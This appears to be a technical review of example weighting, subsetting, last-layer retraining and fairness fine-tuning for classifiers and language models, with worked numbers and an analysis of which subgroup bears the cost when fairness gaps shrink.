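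Subsetting does badly in this range. Cutting the common class to the size of the rare one raises δ from 0.2 to 0.5, and both classes then have an error of 9.1%, nearly as high as the rare class's error without weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsetting works better than weighting for large networks that fit all their training data, so the better choice depends on whether the model can fit the data.

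Stromberg and colleagues tested their formula on a network fine-tuned to recognise straight hair in CelebA photos, where 21% of the people have it. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 photos of planes and trucks, 9% of which show planes. They retrained the last layer on random subsets of held-out data, ten times for each subset size. The best weight grew as the subsets shrank, as the theory predicts. On CelebA with 20 examples, the formula's weight gave a much lower worst-class error than weighting by the class ratio. With 1,000 examples, the two weights were almost identical and neither was the best.

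To apply the formula, they set d to the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance in the last layer's features, which mostly vary together. This "effective dimension" was three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. They call the method heuristic, and the choice of d can change the weight substantially. In the running example, 12% of the comments are toxic, the class ratio is 7.3, and BERT produces 768 features. If all the features count, δ is 0.077 and the equal-error weight is 10.3. If only three count, the weight is 7.3.

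The problem is harder with cells. Subgroup A has only 300 toxic comments, fewer than half the number of features (768), so if the two-class result carried over to cells and all the features counted, no finite weight would equalise the errors. The safest course is to choose the weights on validation data, and to allow weights beyond full balance if the goal is to improve the worst cell. If a single number s moves the cells from their natural shares (s = 0) to equal shares (s = 1), this means trying values of s above 1. For example, s = 1.2 gives a toxic comment in A a weight of 9.8, compared with 8.33 at full balance.

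## Applying weights while fine-tuning a pretrained model

After computing the weights, a developer still has to choose which parameters to train, when to stop, how strongly to regularise, and whether to apply the weights through the loss, the sampler or the dataset. These choices can determine whether sensible weights help the worst cell at all.

### Which parameters to train

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, about 109 million in the base version of BERT. It can build new features for a neglected subgroup, but the model can also memorise the subgroup's few examples.

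LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained parameters and learns a small correction to some of the network's matrices. It replaces a matrix W with W + sBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and s is a fixed scale. If W is 768 × 768 and the thin matrices have rank 8, the correction has 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in W. LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, so it is common for language models with billions of parameters.

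Last-layer retraining fits only the final linear layer, which has 1,538 parameters in a two-class classifier built on BERT. It is quick, but it can't add a feature that the rest of the network lacks.

None of the studies in this section tests both LoRA and full fine-tuning with the same example weights, so it is unclear how far the evidence on one applies to the other. A small LoRA rank limits how much the model can memorise, which might make the effect of the example weights last longer during training, but this is a guess.

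### Loss, sampler or subset

Upweighting and upsampling have the same objective in expectation, but they behave differently on the small batches used in training. A batch of 32 comments drawn uniformly from the running example contains 0.96 toxic comments from subgroup A on average, and 38% of batches contain none. With loss weights, these comments therefore have no effect on many updates and a large effect on others, where their gradient is multiplied by 8.33. A sampler that draws the four cells equally puts about eight of these comments in every batch, so the updates are steadier. The drawback is that it repeats the same 300 comments, drawing each about 8.33 times per pass through the data, while it draws a harmless comment from B about once in three passes.

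Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, divide each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch, which keeps updates about the same size as in unweighted training. This works well for large batches but weakens the effect of the weights in small ones. With one comment per batch, the weight cancels and the training is unweighted. When several processors share a batch, Sana and colleagues sum the weights across all of them, which avoids most of the problem.

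### Long runs and class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues (2024) compared upweighting, upsampling and subsetting in long fine-tuning runs. They balanced only the classes, which requires no subgroup labels, and measured worst-group accuracy over the cells. The common class outnumbers the rare one by 3.31 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.71 to 1 in CelebA and 7.85 to 1 in Civil Comments. Their fourth benchmark, MultiNLI, already has balanced classes.

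They used BERT for text and ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, for photos, and repeated the image experiments with two other image model families, Swin and ResNet. Each result is an average over three random seeds. They trained without early stopping until the training loss was about 0.001 or lower on the three imbalanced datasets, which took 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on each of the others.

On CelebA and Civil Comments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but by the end of training they did no better than fine-tuning without class balancing. Results were similar for the other image networks.

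LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest subgroup of the rare class, which in CelebA is the 1,387 photos of blond men. Over 20 epochs, upsampling shows the network each blond photo about 67 times and each non-blond photo about 12 times. Once the network has memorised those 1,387 photos, showing them again teaches it little about other blond men. The weights also have less effect as the network fits all its training data, for the reasons given in the previous section.

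This result qualifies an influential 2022 argument by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues that simple data balancing, even of the classes alone, achieves competitive worst-group accuracy. They saw the collapse only in synthetic data with a linear classifier. On real datasets, they used cell labels to tune their training settings extensively.

The numbers show how much that matters. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list results for class upsampling with early stopping, which they credit to Idrissi's team and one follow-up paper. Next to them are their own results for class-balanced fine-tuning without early stopping. Worst-group accuracy was:

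| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Civil Comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class balancing, stopped early | 74.5% | 76.8% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| Class balancing, full run | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |

Early stopping does better by 17.5 points on Civil Comments and 9.6 points on CelebA, the two datasets where the collapse occurs, and worse on the other two. The rows come from different teams with different training set-ups, and the CelebA result with early stopping has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so only the difference on Civil Comments is clearly large.

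A developer who fine-tunes with a class or cell sampler should therefore save the model at regular intervals and keep the version with the best worst-cell accuracy on validation data. Without cell labels, worst-class accuracy may be a reasonable substitute. In the 2024 experiments, selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three imbalanced datasets, although the choice was between methods, not stopping points.

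There is less evidence on regularisation. LaBonte and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 on every dataset without tuning it. None of the fine-tuning studies here varies regularisation strength while holding the example weights fixed, so a developer still has to tune the two together.

### When subsetting removes the wrong examples

Subsetting avoids the repetition because it shows the model each remaining example once per epoch. It did best on CelebA but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The results differ because the small cells are in different places in the two datasets.

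| Waterbirds cell | Original | After class subsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |

Landbirds are the more common class, so subsetting removes 70% of them at random. This leaves about 56 photos of landbirds on water, which were already few, and cuts their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%. In CelebA, the more common class is people who aren't blond, and it contains similar numbers of women and men. Subsetting leaves over 11,000 photos of each and raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

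The running example resembles Waterbirds. Harmless comments are the common class, and only 700 of the 8,800 mention a religion. Cutting the class to 1,200 comments would leave about 95 of those 700. With so few examples, the model might well flag more harmless comments about religion by mistake. Subsetting by cell keeps 300 of the 700, but it requires subgroup labels.

### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise between subsetting and upsampling:

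1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the original one.
2. Remove examples of the common class at random until the data have this ratio.
3. Fine-tune on what is left, with a sampler that draws the classes equally often.

A ratio of 1:1 is plain subsetting, and the original ratio is plain upsampling. With 3:1, the developer in the running example would keep 3,600 harmless comments, including about 286 on religion, and all 1,200 toxic ones. Each toxic comment would appear about twice per epoch, instead of about four times under full upsampling.

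Comparing these methods by epochs can be misleading because the smaller dataset has shorter epochs. For the same number of gradient steps, each toxic comment appears equally often under the mixture and under upsampling, since half of every batch is toxic in both. A fair comparison has to report steps as well as epochs.

The mixture did better than subsetting, upsampling and upweighting on two of the three datasets. With the ratio chosen on validation data, its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% on Waterbirds (2:1) and 77.6% on Civil Comments (3:1). On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse, but subsetting did better, at 74.1%. LaBonte and colleagues also tried skipping the second step and drawing the classes from the full dataset at a ratio such as 2:1. This did worse than the mixture because it leaves some of the class imbalance in place.

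### Larger models

Earlier work on networks that could fit all their training data found that larger models had higher worst-group error, even with weights. LaBonte and colleagues tested this in pretrained models, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, with about 3 million to 100 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, it stayed flat or fell, most severely on Civil Comments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so measuring it alone would have missed the lack of improvement in the worst group.

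Larger models don't always have higher worst-group accuracy. On Civil Comments, it declined slightly once BERT was large enough to fit every training comment, but on the two image datasets it kept rising with model size. With ResNets on CelebA, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy but didn't make larger models better.

Even with balanced classes, the cells differed in how widely their features spread. LaBonte and colleagues measured each cell's spread in its most variable direction, using the largest eigenvalue of its feature covariance matrix. Within a class, the rarer cell almost always spread more widely than the common one. On CelebA and Civil Comments, the class with the larger difference in spread also had the larger accuracy gap in every run. This may help explain why equal numbers need not produce equal accuracy, but the correlation doesn't show that the spread causes the errors.

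### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, a method that Kirichenko, Izmailov and colleagues introduced, postpones the balancing until after fine-tuning. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar describe the original procedure:

1. Fine-tune the whole network on the training data without weights.
2. Take held-out data with cell labels, usually half of the validation set.
3. Keep all the examples from its smallest cell, and reduce every other cell to the same size at random.
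4. Compute the features of these examples with the frozen network, and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression. An L1 penalty, which pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, limits overfitting.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten random subsets and average the results.
6. Choose the strength of the penalty on the other half of the validation set.

Refitting the last layer assumes that unweighted fine-tuning learns the useful features but that the last layer relies too heavily on the misleading ones. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this on CelebA in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. A small ResNet trained on the unbalanced photos had an average accuracy of 94.6% but only 26.8% on the worst cell. They cut the hair out of some photos, placed it on a grey background, and refitted the last layer on 428 of these images, balanced over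 the cells. Worst-cell accuracy on the remaining hair images was 86.3%. A network trained on balanced photos from the start reached 82.7% in the same test, so the unbalanced training had not stopped the first network from learning about hair.

The procedure is harder with a small dataset. If the developer in the running example holds out 2,000 comments, 60 of them are toxic comments from A, so each balanced subset has 240 comments for 768 features. The last layer can probably fit all 240, so the penalty matters a great deal. Averaging ten subsets doesn't help with the rarest cell, because all ten contain the same 60 comments.

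LaBonte and colleagues used a simpler version in 2023. They sampled equally from the four cells, using all the held-out data, and replaced the tuned L1 penalty with a fixed L2 penalty. They also tested two variants that need fewer labels.

*Class-balanced last-layer retraining* draws the classes equally instead of the cells, so it needs no subgroup labels.

*Selective last-layer fine-tuning*, or SELF, selects the held-out examples on which the fine-tuned model and a version of it saved early in training make different predictions. Rare cells tend to make up a larger share of these examples than of the data as a whole. The developer labels only the selected examples, sometimes as few as 20, and continues training the existing last layer on them instead of starting a new one. The developer still needs a small validation set with cell labels to choose SELF's settings.

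Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Civil Comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced fine-tuning of all layers | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Class-balanced last layer | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

On Civil Comments, balancing the classes came within 1.4 points of balancing the cells, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the cell-balanced result. This is encouraging for toxicity data without subgroup labels, though lowering the unweighted model's threshold might work as well. On CelebA, where blond men are very rare, balancing the cells scored 13.3 points higher than balancing the classes. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, retraining the last layer with class balancing lowered worst-group accuracy.

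### Why retraining the last layer helps

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) also reported an apparent gain from splitting the training data in two, fine-tuning on the first part, and retraining the last layer on the second part with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than after class-balanced fine-tuning on all the data, although both parts had the same shortage of rare cells.

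Two years later, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) withdrew most of these claims. They varied the ratio of rare to common cells from 0.05 to 1, separately for the fine-tuning data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the fine-tuning data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. On each of the four datasets, with the benchmark's natural mixture and no class balancing, retraining either made no clear difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

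They attribute the apparent free gain to how the comparison was set up. The 2023 baseline used class upsampling, which collapses in long training runs on CelebA and Civil Comments, so there was much room for improvement. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, where landbirds on water make up 39% of the photos, compared with 3.8% in the training set.

Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer with balanced classes recovered the accuracy of the best class-balanced model, to within one standard deviation, even after fine-tuning with a bad balancing method. On CelebA, for example, upweighting the classes while fine-tuning all layers did very poorly, but a new last layer on the same features did as well as the best method. So the collapse seems to damage the last layer much more than the features, and a developer who has fine-tuned a model for too long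 may not need to start again.

They first suspected that fine-tuning squeezed the features of each class into a single point on the training data but not on held-out data, which would make held-out data special. They found no such squeezing within the usual number of epochs. The retrained last layer was also still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, so weights in the last layer have plenty of time to take effect.

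The same paper explains why some methods appear to work without cell labels. Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, retrains the last layer on held-out examples with weights proportional to

β_y × exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

Here β_y is one over the number of held-out examples in the class, p̂ᵢ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the correct label of example i, and γ controls how strongly the method upweights hard examples. With γ = 4, an example at p̂ = 0.1 has about 30 times the weight of one at p̂ = 0.95. Since the rare cells contain more of the hard examples, this balances the cells indirectly. With γ = 0, the method is ordinary class balancing. Like other methods that upweight hard examples, it also gives large weights to mislabelled ones.

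Alloula and colleagues changed the shares of subgroups and found that this hardly affected a retrained last layer. Deep feature reweighting balances cells, which also breaks the link between subgroup and label. The last-layer results are compatible with the finding of Alloula and colleagues if that link causes most of the gap in these benchmarks.

Mao and colleagues also added a fairness penalty to the loss, such as the difference in error rates between subgroups. When they trained the whole network with this penalty, it looked fair on the training data but much less so on the test data. Fitting only the last layer improved all the fairness metrics and narrowed the gap between training and test results. Combining the penalty with cell-balanced data gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although penalties generally reduced accuracy somewhat.

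### Large language and vision-language models

Most of the evidence above comes from models with around 100 million parameters or fewer. There is much less direct evidence on demographic weights in models with billions of parameters, and the experiments measure such different things that their results are hard to combine. The largest model in the demographic tests below has 8 billion parameters, and none of these tests measures a classifier's error rates by subgroup, which the developer in the running example needs to know.

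Some related studies use smaller models or other interventions. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde's *Robust Debias* (2026) fine-tunes BERT-like models to fill in missing words while minimising the worst loss over topics such as gender and religion. They report less stereotyping with little drop in performance. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) uses Kamiran and Calders's weights to train biased-text detectors with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These weights balance the kinds of bias and the labels, not the people whom the detector judges. For vision-language models, Alloula and colleagues changed the mixture of X-rays rather than weighting them. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) combines LoRA with losses that target subgroup gaps.

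A language model's loss is usually an average over tokens, the pieces of words it reads and writes, so a long text counts for more than a short one. If texts from group A average 50 tokens and texts from group B average 100, a text from B has on average twice the influence of one from A before the developer adds any weights.

Weighting tokens can change what a large model learns. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) fine-tuned two models with LoRA for three epochs on legal questions, where citations accounted for 81% of the loss and answers for 5%. Giving answers, citations and other prose equal shares of the loss raised the AUC on facts in the training data from 0.652 to 0.760 for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, and from 0.630 to 0.748 for a Llama model with 8 billion. The groups are kinds of token, not people, so the result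 is not evidence about fairness, but it shows that weights can have a large effect in a short LoRA run.

**Text and image generators.** *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) compares how well a generator does for women and men, using precision (the share of generated examples that resemble real ones) and recall (the share of real examples that the generator could have produced). Its reweighting baseline weights each gender by its share of the real data divided by its share of the model's output. If women are the subject of 25% of real biographies and 20% of generated ones, biographies of women get a weight of 1.25. These weights are meant to correct how often each gender appears, and any effect on quality is a by-product.

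Vérine and colleagues compared this with min-max training, which minimises the loss of whichever gender is doing worse, much like group DRO. The table shows the gender gap in precision plus recall, in percentage points. The first four models write biographies, and the last two are diffusion models that generate faces.

| Model | Pretrained | Reweighted | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 32.7 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
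| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40.4 | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 33.0 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 28.8 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| Diffusion model, first version | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Diffusion model, second version | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Vérine and colleagues call the results of reweighting mixed, which is fair for precision and recall taken separately. For example, the smallest Llama model's precision gap rose slightly, from 21.2 to 21.3 points. The combined gap fell in all six cases, but by only 0.1 points in one, and the text models still had combined gaps of at least 27 points. The table has no row for fine-tuning without weights, so part of the reduction may come from fine-tuning itself.

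**Reward models.** A reward model scores possible responses, and developers use the scores to train a chat model. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that are less accurate for users with unusual preferences. It fine-tunes Qwen3-4B with LoRA on two sets of simulated users. The minority is the 15% of users with the rarest preferences, so it is defined by taste rather than demographics. The table shows how often the model picked the response that the user preferred.

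| | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With a learned representation of each user | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, with weights | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Weights raised minority accuracy by about 3 points on both datasets. Majority accuracy rose by 0.8 points on one and fell by 2.0 on the other. The minority in Personal-LLM has 300 test pairs, so a 3-point gain is about nine pairs. Information about the user helped far more than weights did, as one would expect if the standard model's problem was a missing input.

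Zhao and colleagues also tested only small minority weights (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) and reported the one that was best for the majority. Even a weight of 1.3 gives the minority under 19% of the total weight, and full balance would require about 5.7. They also tried continuing training on minority data alone, which raised minority accuracy on DSP to 82.7% but cut majority accuracy to 49.4%. Their own method trains a separate model for each group and then trains a single model to imitate all of them, which avoided most of this trade-off between groups.

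**Preferences of demographic groups.** Sana and colleagues ran the clearest test of demographic weights. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people made 57,750 comparisons between chatbot responses. They wanted the models to reflect the preferences of American adults, whom the raters do not represent well.

Sana and colleagues used a method for selecting citizens' assemblies. An algorithm defines a lottery over panels of 145 raters that match the US population on seven attributes, such as age, religion and education, which gives each rater i a probability πᵢ of being on the panel. They trained one model on the comparisons of a single randomly drawn panel and another on all the comparisons, with rater i's average loss weighted by πᵢ. The weighted loss equals the panel loss averaged over all possible panels, so the two methods have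 the same objective in expectation.

GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions against a list of principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. For the 8-billion-parameter model, weighted training beat unweighted training in 52.0% of comparisons (uncertainty interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel beat unweighted training in 61.8%, despite using a tenth of the data. Weighting had an even smaller advantage in the smaller models.

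The 52% reflects more than demographic weights, because the weighted loss, unlike the unweighted baseline, also gives people who made many comparisons no more influence than people who made few. The panel's larger advantage is harder to explain. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, which is two passes through the full data but about 20 through the panel's, and the panel model's parameters moved further from their starting point. Training the panel model for fewer steps narrowed the differences without changing the order. The experiment also used only one panel, and another draw from the same lottery might have done better or worse.

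## Checking which subgroup pays for a smaller gap

In the reward-model experiments by Zhao, Ni and colleagues, weights narrowed the gap between minority and majority by 2.2 points on Personal-LLM and by 5.0 points on DSP. The minority gained equally on both, so the whole difference comes from the majority. Comparing only the gaps would make weights look twice as effective on DSP.

### Splitting the change in a gap

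Let e be an error rate, such as the false negative rate. One subgroup starts with the higher rate, e_high, and the other with the lower rate, e_low. The gap narrows by

(e_high before − e_high after) + (e_low after − e_low before)

The first bracket is the gain of the subgroup that the model served worse, and the second is the loss of the subgroup that it served better. The share of the narrowing that comes from the loss is

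loss share = (e_low after − e_low before) / total narrowing

On DSP, the majority lost 2.0 points and the gap shrank by 5.0, so the majority's loss accounts for 2.0 / 5.0 = 40% of the reduction. On Personal-LLM, the majority gained 0.8 points, so the share is −0.8 / 2.2 = −36%. A negative share means both subgroups improved, while a share above 100% means both got worse and the better-served subgroup lost more. If the gap widens or changes direction, the share is misleading, and the developer should compare the two subgroups' changes directly.

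### A simulation of who loses

Ionescu and colleagues calculated this share for Kamiran and Calders's weights, using simulated data so they could set the size and base rate of each subgroup. Subgroup A made up 20% or 50% of the data and had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, giving six conditions. Subgroup B's base rate was always 10%. In each of 3,000 runs, they drew 10,000 people per condition and trained six classifiers on 70% of them, with and without the weights. The classifiers were two logistic regressions, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network.

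The condition that most resembles the running example has A as a minority with the higher base rate. With logistic regression, the false negative rate in A rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, and the gap between the subgroups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Most of that narrowing was A's loss. The cost was smaller when the subgroup with the higher base rate was larger:

| Share of the data held by the subgroup with the higher base rate | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Loss share |
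|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 or 5.3 points | 48 or 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The middle row has two values because the base rates were 13.5% and 10% in one condition and 10% and 7% in the other.

Rates don't show how many people are affected. In a population of 10,000 with 2,000 members of A, the first row means about 16 more missed cases in A and about 17 fewer in B. The weights hardly changed the total number of missed cases but moved some from B to A. Because A is a quarter the size of B, the change per person was about four times as large in A.

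Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition, so someone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement with no downside. Misses and false alarms count equally in accuracy, and here they nearly cancelled. For every 10,000 members of A, the weighted model flagged 154 fewer people, of whom 82 had the condition and about 72 didn't. This is expected at a threshold of 0.5, because people whose scores are close to the threshold have about an even chance of having the condition. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and in medicine it can be much worse.

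The pattern held across the classifiers. The false negative rate rose by 3.9 points (gradient boosting) to 6.2 points (logistic regression with a penalty) for a higher-base-rate minority, and by 1.4 to 2.3 points for a majority. The decision tree gave the worst outcome. Before weighting, its false negative rates in A and B differed by only 0.3 points. Afterwards, A's rate was 4.3 points higher than B's because it had risen by 4.5 points while B's had barely moved.

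### Why the smaller subgroup moves furthest

In a logistic regression that has the subgroup as an input, Kamiran and Calders's weights shift each subgroup's log-odds by

log-odds(overall base rate) − log-odds(subgroup's base rate)

This is the constant shift that weights cause in any well-specified model with plenty of data. It moves both subgroups towards the overall base rate, which is closer to the larger subgroup's base rate. With A at 20% of the data, the overall rate is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%, so the log-odds shift by −0.26 in A and only about +0.08 in B. The two shifts always differ by the difference between the subgroups' log-odds, here 0.34, and the subgroups' sizes determine how it is divided between them. If the subgroup with the higher base rate is the majority, its shift is −0.07.

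The rise in false negatives depends on more than the shift. With subgroups of equal size, the shifts were nearly the same (−0.16 to −0.18), yet the false negative rate rose by 3.6 points in one condition and 5.3 in the other. Ionescu and colleagues attribute the difference to the second subgroup having more of its positive cases close to the threshold.

These results come from simulated data with accurate labels, one binary attribute, one kind of weight and one threshold. The other inputs were independent of the subgroup, so the models could tell A from B only because the attribute was an input. Many clinical teams now leave race out of their models. A model would then have to infer race from correlated variables, and the harm might fall on different people. The classifiers were also small and trained from scratch. A large fine-tuned network may shift less if it trains until the weights no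 longer affect it. I still expect a shift in the same direction after a short fine-tuning run on a subgroup that is obvious from the text.

### When the labels under-record a subgroup

The same weights can help if the recorded base rate is wrong. Suppose that A's true base rate is 13.5% but clinicians record only half of its cases, at random. The data then show 6.75% in A and 10% in B, so A appears to have the lower base rate, and the weights raise its log-odds by about 0.35. Every patient in A needs a correction of at least 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), so the weights repair roughly half of the underestimate. The shift happens to be in the right direction, but it is too small because the weights move A toward the overall recorded rate of 9.35%, not its true rate.

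The choice of label matters a great deal when predicting postpartum depression. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) studied 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after a birth. They predicted the screening result instead of a recorded diagnosis, because women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to be diagnosed or treated. Minority patients' odds of screening positive were about 1.4 times those of non-Hispanic White patients.

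Without weights, the models' false negative rate was 18.4 points lower for minority patients than for White patients. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, it was 1.8 points higher. The weights narrowed the gap but favoured White patients, who had the lower rate of positive screens, and Wong and colleagues warn that this could perpetuate bias against minority patients. If they had trained on diagnoses that were under-recorded in minority patients, the same formula could have favoured minority patients instead.

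Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, used health records from a medical centre where 9.8% of patients in 2019 had recorded postpartum depression. They thought this figure probably reflected who got treatment, so for some versions of their model they calculated the weights from a published rate of one in seven. They preferred to remove race from the inputs, which gave the best combination of performance and fairness. Reviewers had also doubted that clinicians could interpret race as a predictor.

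A test set usually has the same omissions as the training set, so if a weighted model correctly flags an unrecorded case in subgroup A, the prediction is counted as a false alarm. A developer who suspects under-recording should compare the subgroups on a sample that experts have relabelled, because otherwise a real correction will look like a drop in performance.

### How often one subgroup gains at another's expense

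Published results often give only the gap. For example, *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022), a review, lists a postpartum depression model in which reweighting moved the difference in true positive rates from −0.19 to 0.02. The rate could have risen 21 points for one subgroup, fallen 21 points for the other, or some combination of the two.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how eight mitigation methods, including Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, affected both subgroups. They used four kinds of model and five tabular datasets about people, such as income, credit and reoffending records. This gave 32 tasks, each with one sensitive attribute, and they ran every method 20 times per task. A positive prediction was always the favourable outcome, so a higher true positive rate means that more of the people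 who deserve a loan or a good credit rating get one.

Reweighting significantly lowered the true positive rate of the privileged subgroup in 20 of the 32 tasks and never raised it. It raised the rate of the unprivileged subgroup in 18 tasks and never lowered it. On average, the privileged subgroup's rate fell from 70.4% to 64.6%, while the unprivileged subgroup's rose from 60.5% to 66.1%. About half of the change in the gap therefore came from the privileged subgroup's loss, and the unprivileged subgroup ended with the higher average. The largest single loss was from 53.9% to 35.0%.

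The other methods behaved similarly. Across all 256 combinations of method and task, the privileged subgroup's true positive rate fell in 51% and the unprivileged subgroup's rose in 55%. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, which is a little too strong because they didn't show that gains and losses were equal in size or number of people. They also found that larger improvements in fairness came with larger losses for the privileged subgroup, but this is partly arithmetic, because lowering that subgroup's rate is one of the two ways to shrink the gap.

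Results are more mixed when two attributes, such as sex and race, define the subgroups. In 12 such tasks with four subgroups each, reweighting raised the true positive rate of the least favoured subgroup in five tasks and lowered it in none. The rate for the second least favoured subgroup rose in three tasks and fell in three. A developer who checks only the most and least favoured subgroups can miss a loss in the other two.

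Reweighting can also hurt the subgroup it was meant to help. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which covers 366,825 episodes of opioid treatment, reweighting shrank the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients from 25–30 points to 1–5 points when predicting who would drop out. The smaller gaps often came with a higher error rate in one subgroup, and sometimes in both. The gap between patients over 55 and younger ones grew for two of the four models, from 5.3 to 7.5 points with gradient boosting and from 4.4 to 7.4 points with a neural network.

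One way to avoid the transfer is to change the model's decisions only for the subgroup that needs help. Chen, Li and colleagues tried this with MirrorFair, the strongest of their eight methods, by keeping the original predictions for the privileged subgroup. The unprivileged subgroup did as well as before in nearly every task. The privileged subgroup's true positive rate was higher than under full MirrorFair in 16 of the 32 tasks and lower in one. The gaps were larger, and the overall share of favourable decisions rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. A developer could do the same with weights by using the weighted model for subgroup A and the unweighted one for B. Like a separate threshold for A, this requires knowing the subgroup of each new comment, and it may not be possible where a fixed budget caps the number of favourable decisions.

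### Levelling down, and when a loss may be justified

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" for fairness achieved by making every subgroup worse off, or by lowering the better-served ones to the level of the worst. They object that if a cancer-screening model misses more tumours in one subgroup, making it miss more in the other closes the gap without finding any additional tumours. Measures based only on the gap score this as highly as a real improvement.

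This also happens outside the laboratory. Meta changed its ad-delivery system under a legal settlement that required smaller differences in who saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced these differences but raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities, which the settlement's metrics allowed.

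Chen, Li and colleagues found transfers, but they note that earlier studies of images and text found levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that levelling down occurs because large image models can satisfy a fairness constraint almost perfectly on their training data and then fail to generalise. The models for tabular data still made errors on 9% of their training examples, and their gains and losses were similar on new data. A fine-tuned language model is closer to the image models in this respect, so a loss in subgroup B may not come with a gain for A.

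Apparent levelling down sometimes has a harmless cause. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2024), reweighting narrowed the gaps in true and false positive rates of a medical-image classifier. But in one scenario with simulated bias, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 84.7% in one group and from 87.2% to 84.0% in the other. These lower accuracies are close to the 84.8% overall that the unweighted model reached in the scenario without any bias. The biased data had probably given the model a shortcut, which reweighting removed. The model would lose the extra accuracy anyway in a hospital where the shortcut didn't work.

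Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell accept that a loss to one subgroup can be justified in some cases. One is when a good is scarce. If moderators can review only 200 flagged comments a day, catching more insults against believers means catching fewer of something else. Another is when the subgroup has an entrenched advantage. If hiring records overrate men, for example, what the men lose is an unfair advantage. A third is when the loss is necessary to help the other subgroup. One could also argue that an organisation owes people equal treatment even if nobody ends up better off. I find that hard to accept for missed tumours, but more plausible for criminal sentences, where being treated worse than others is itself part of the harm.

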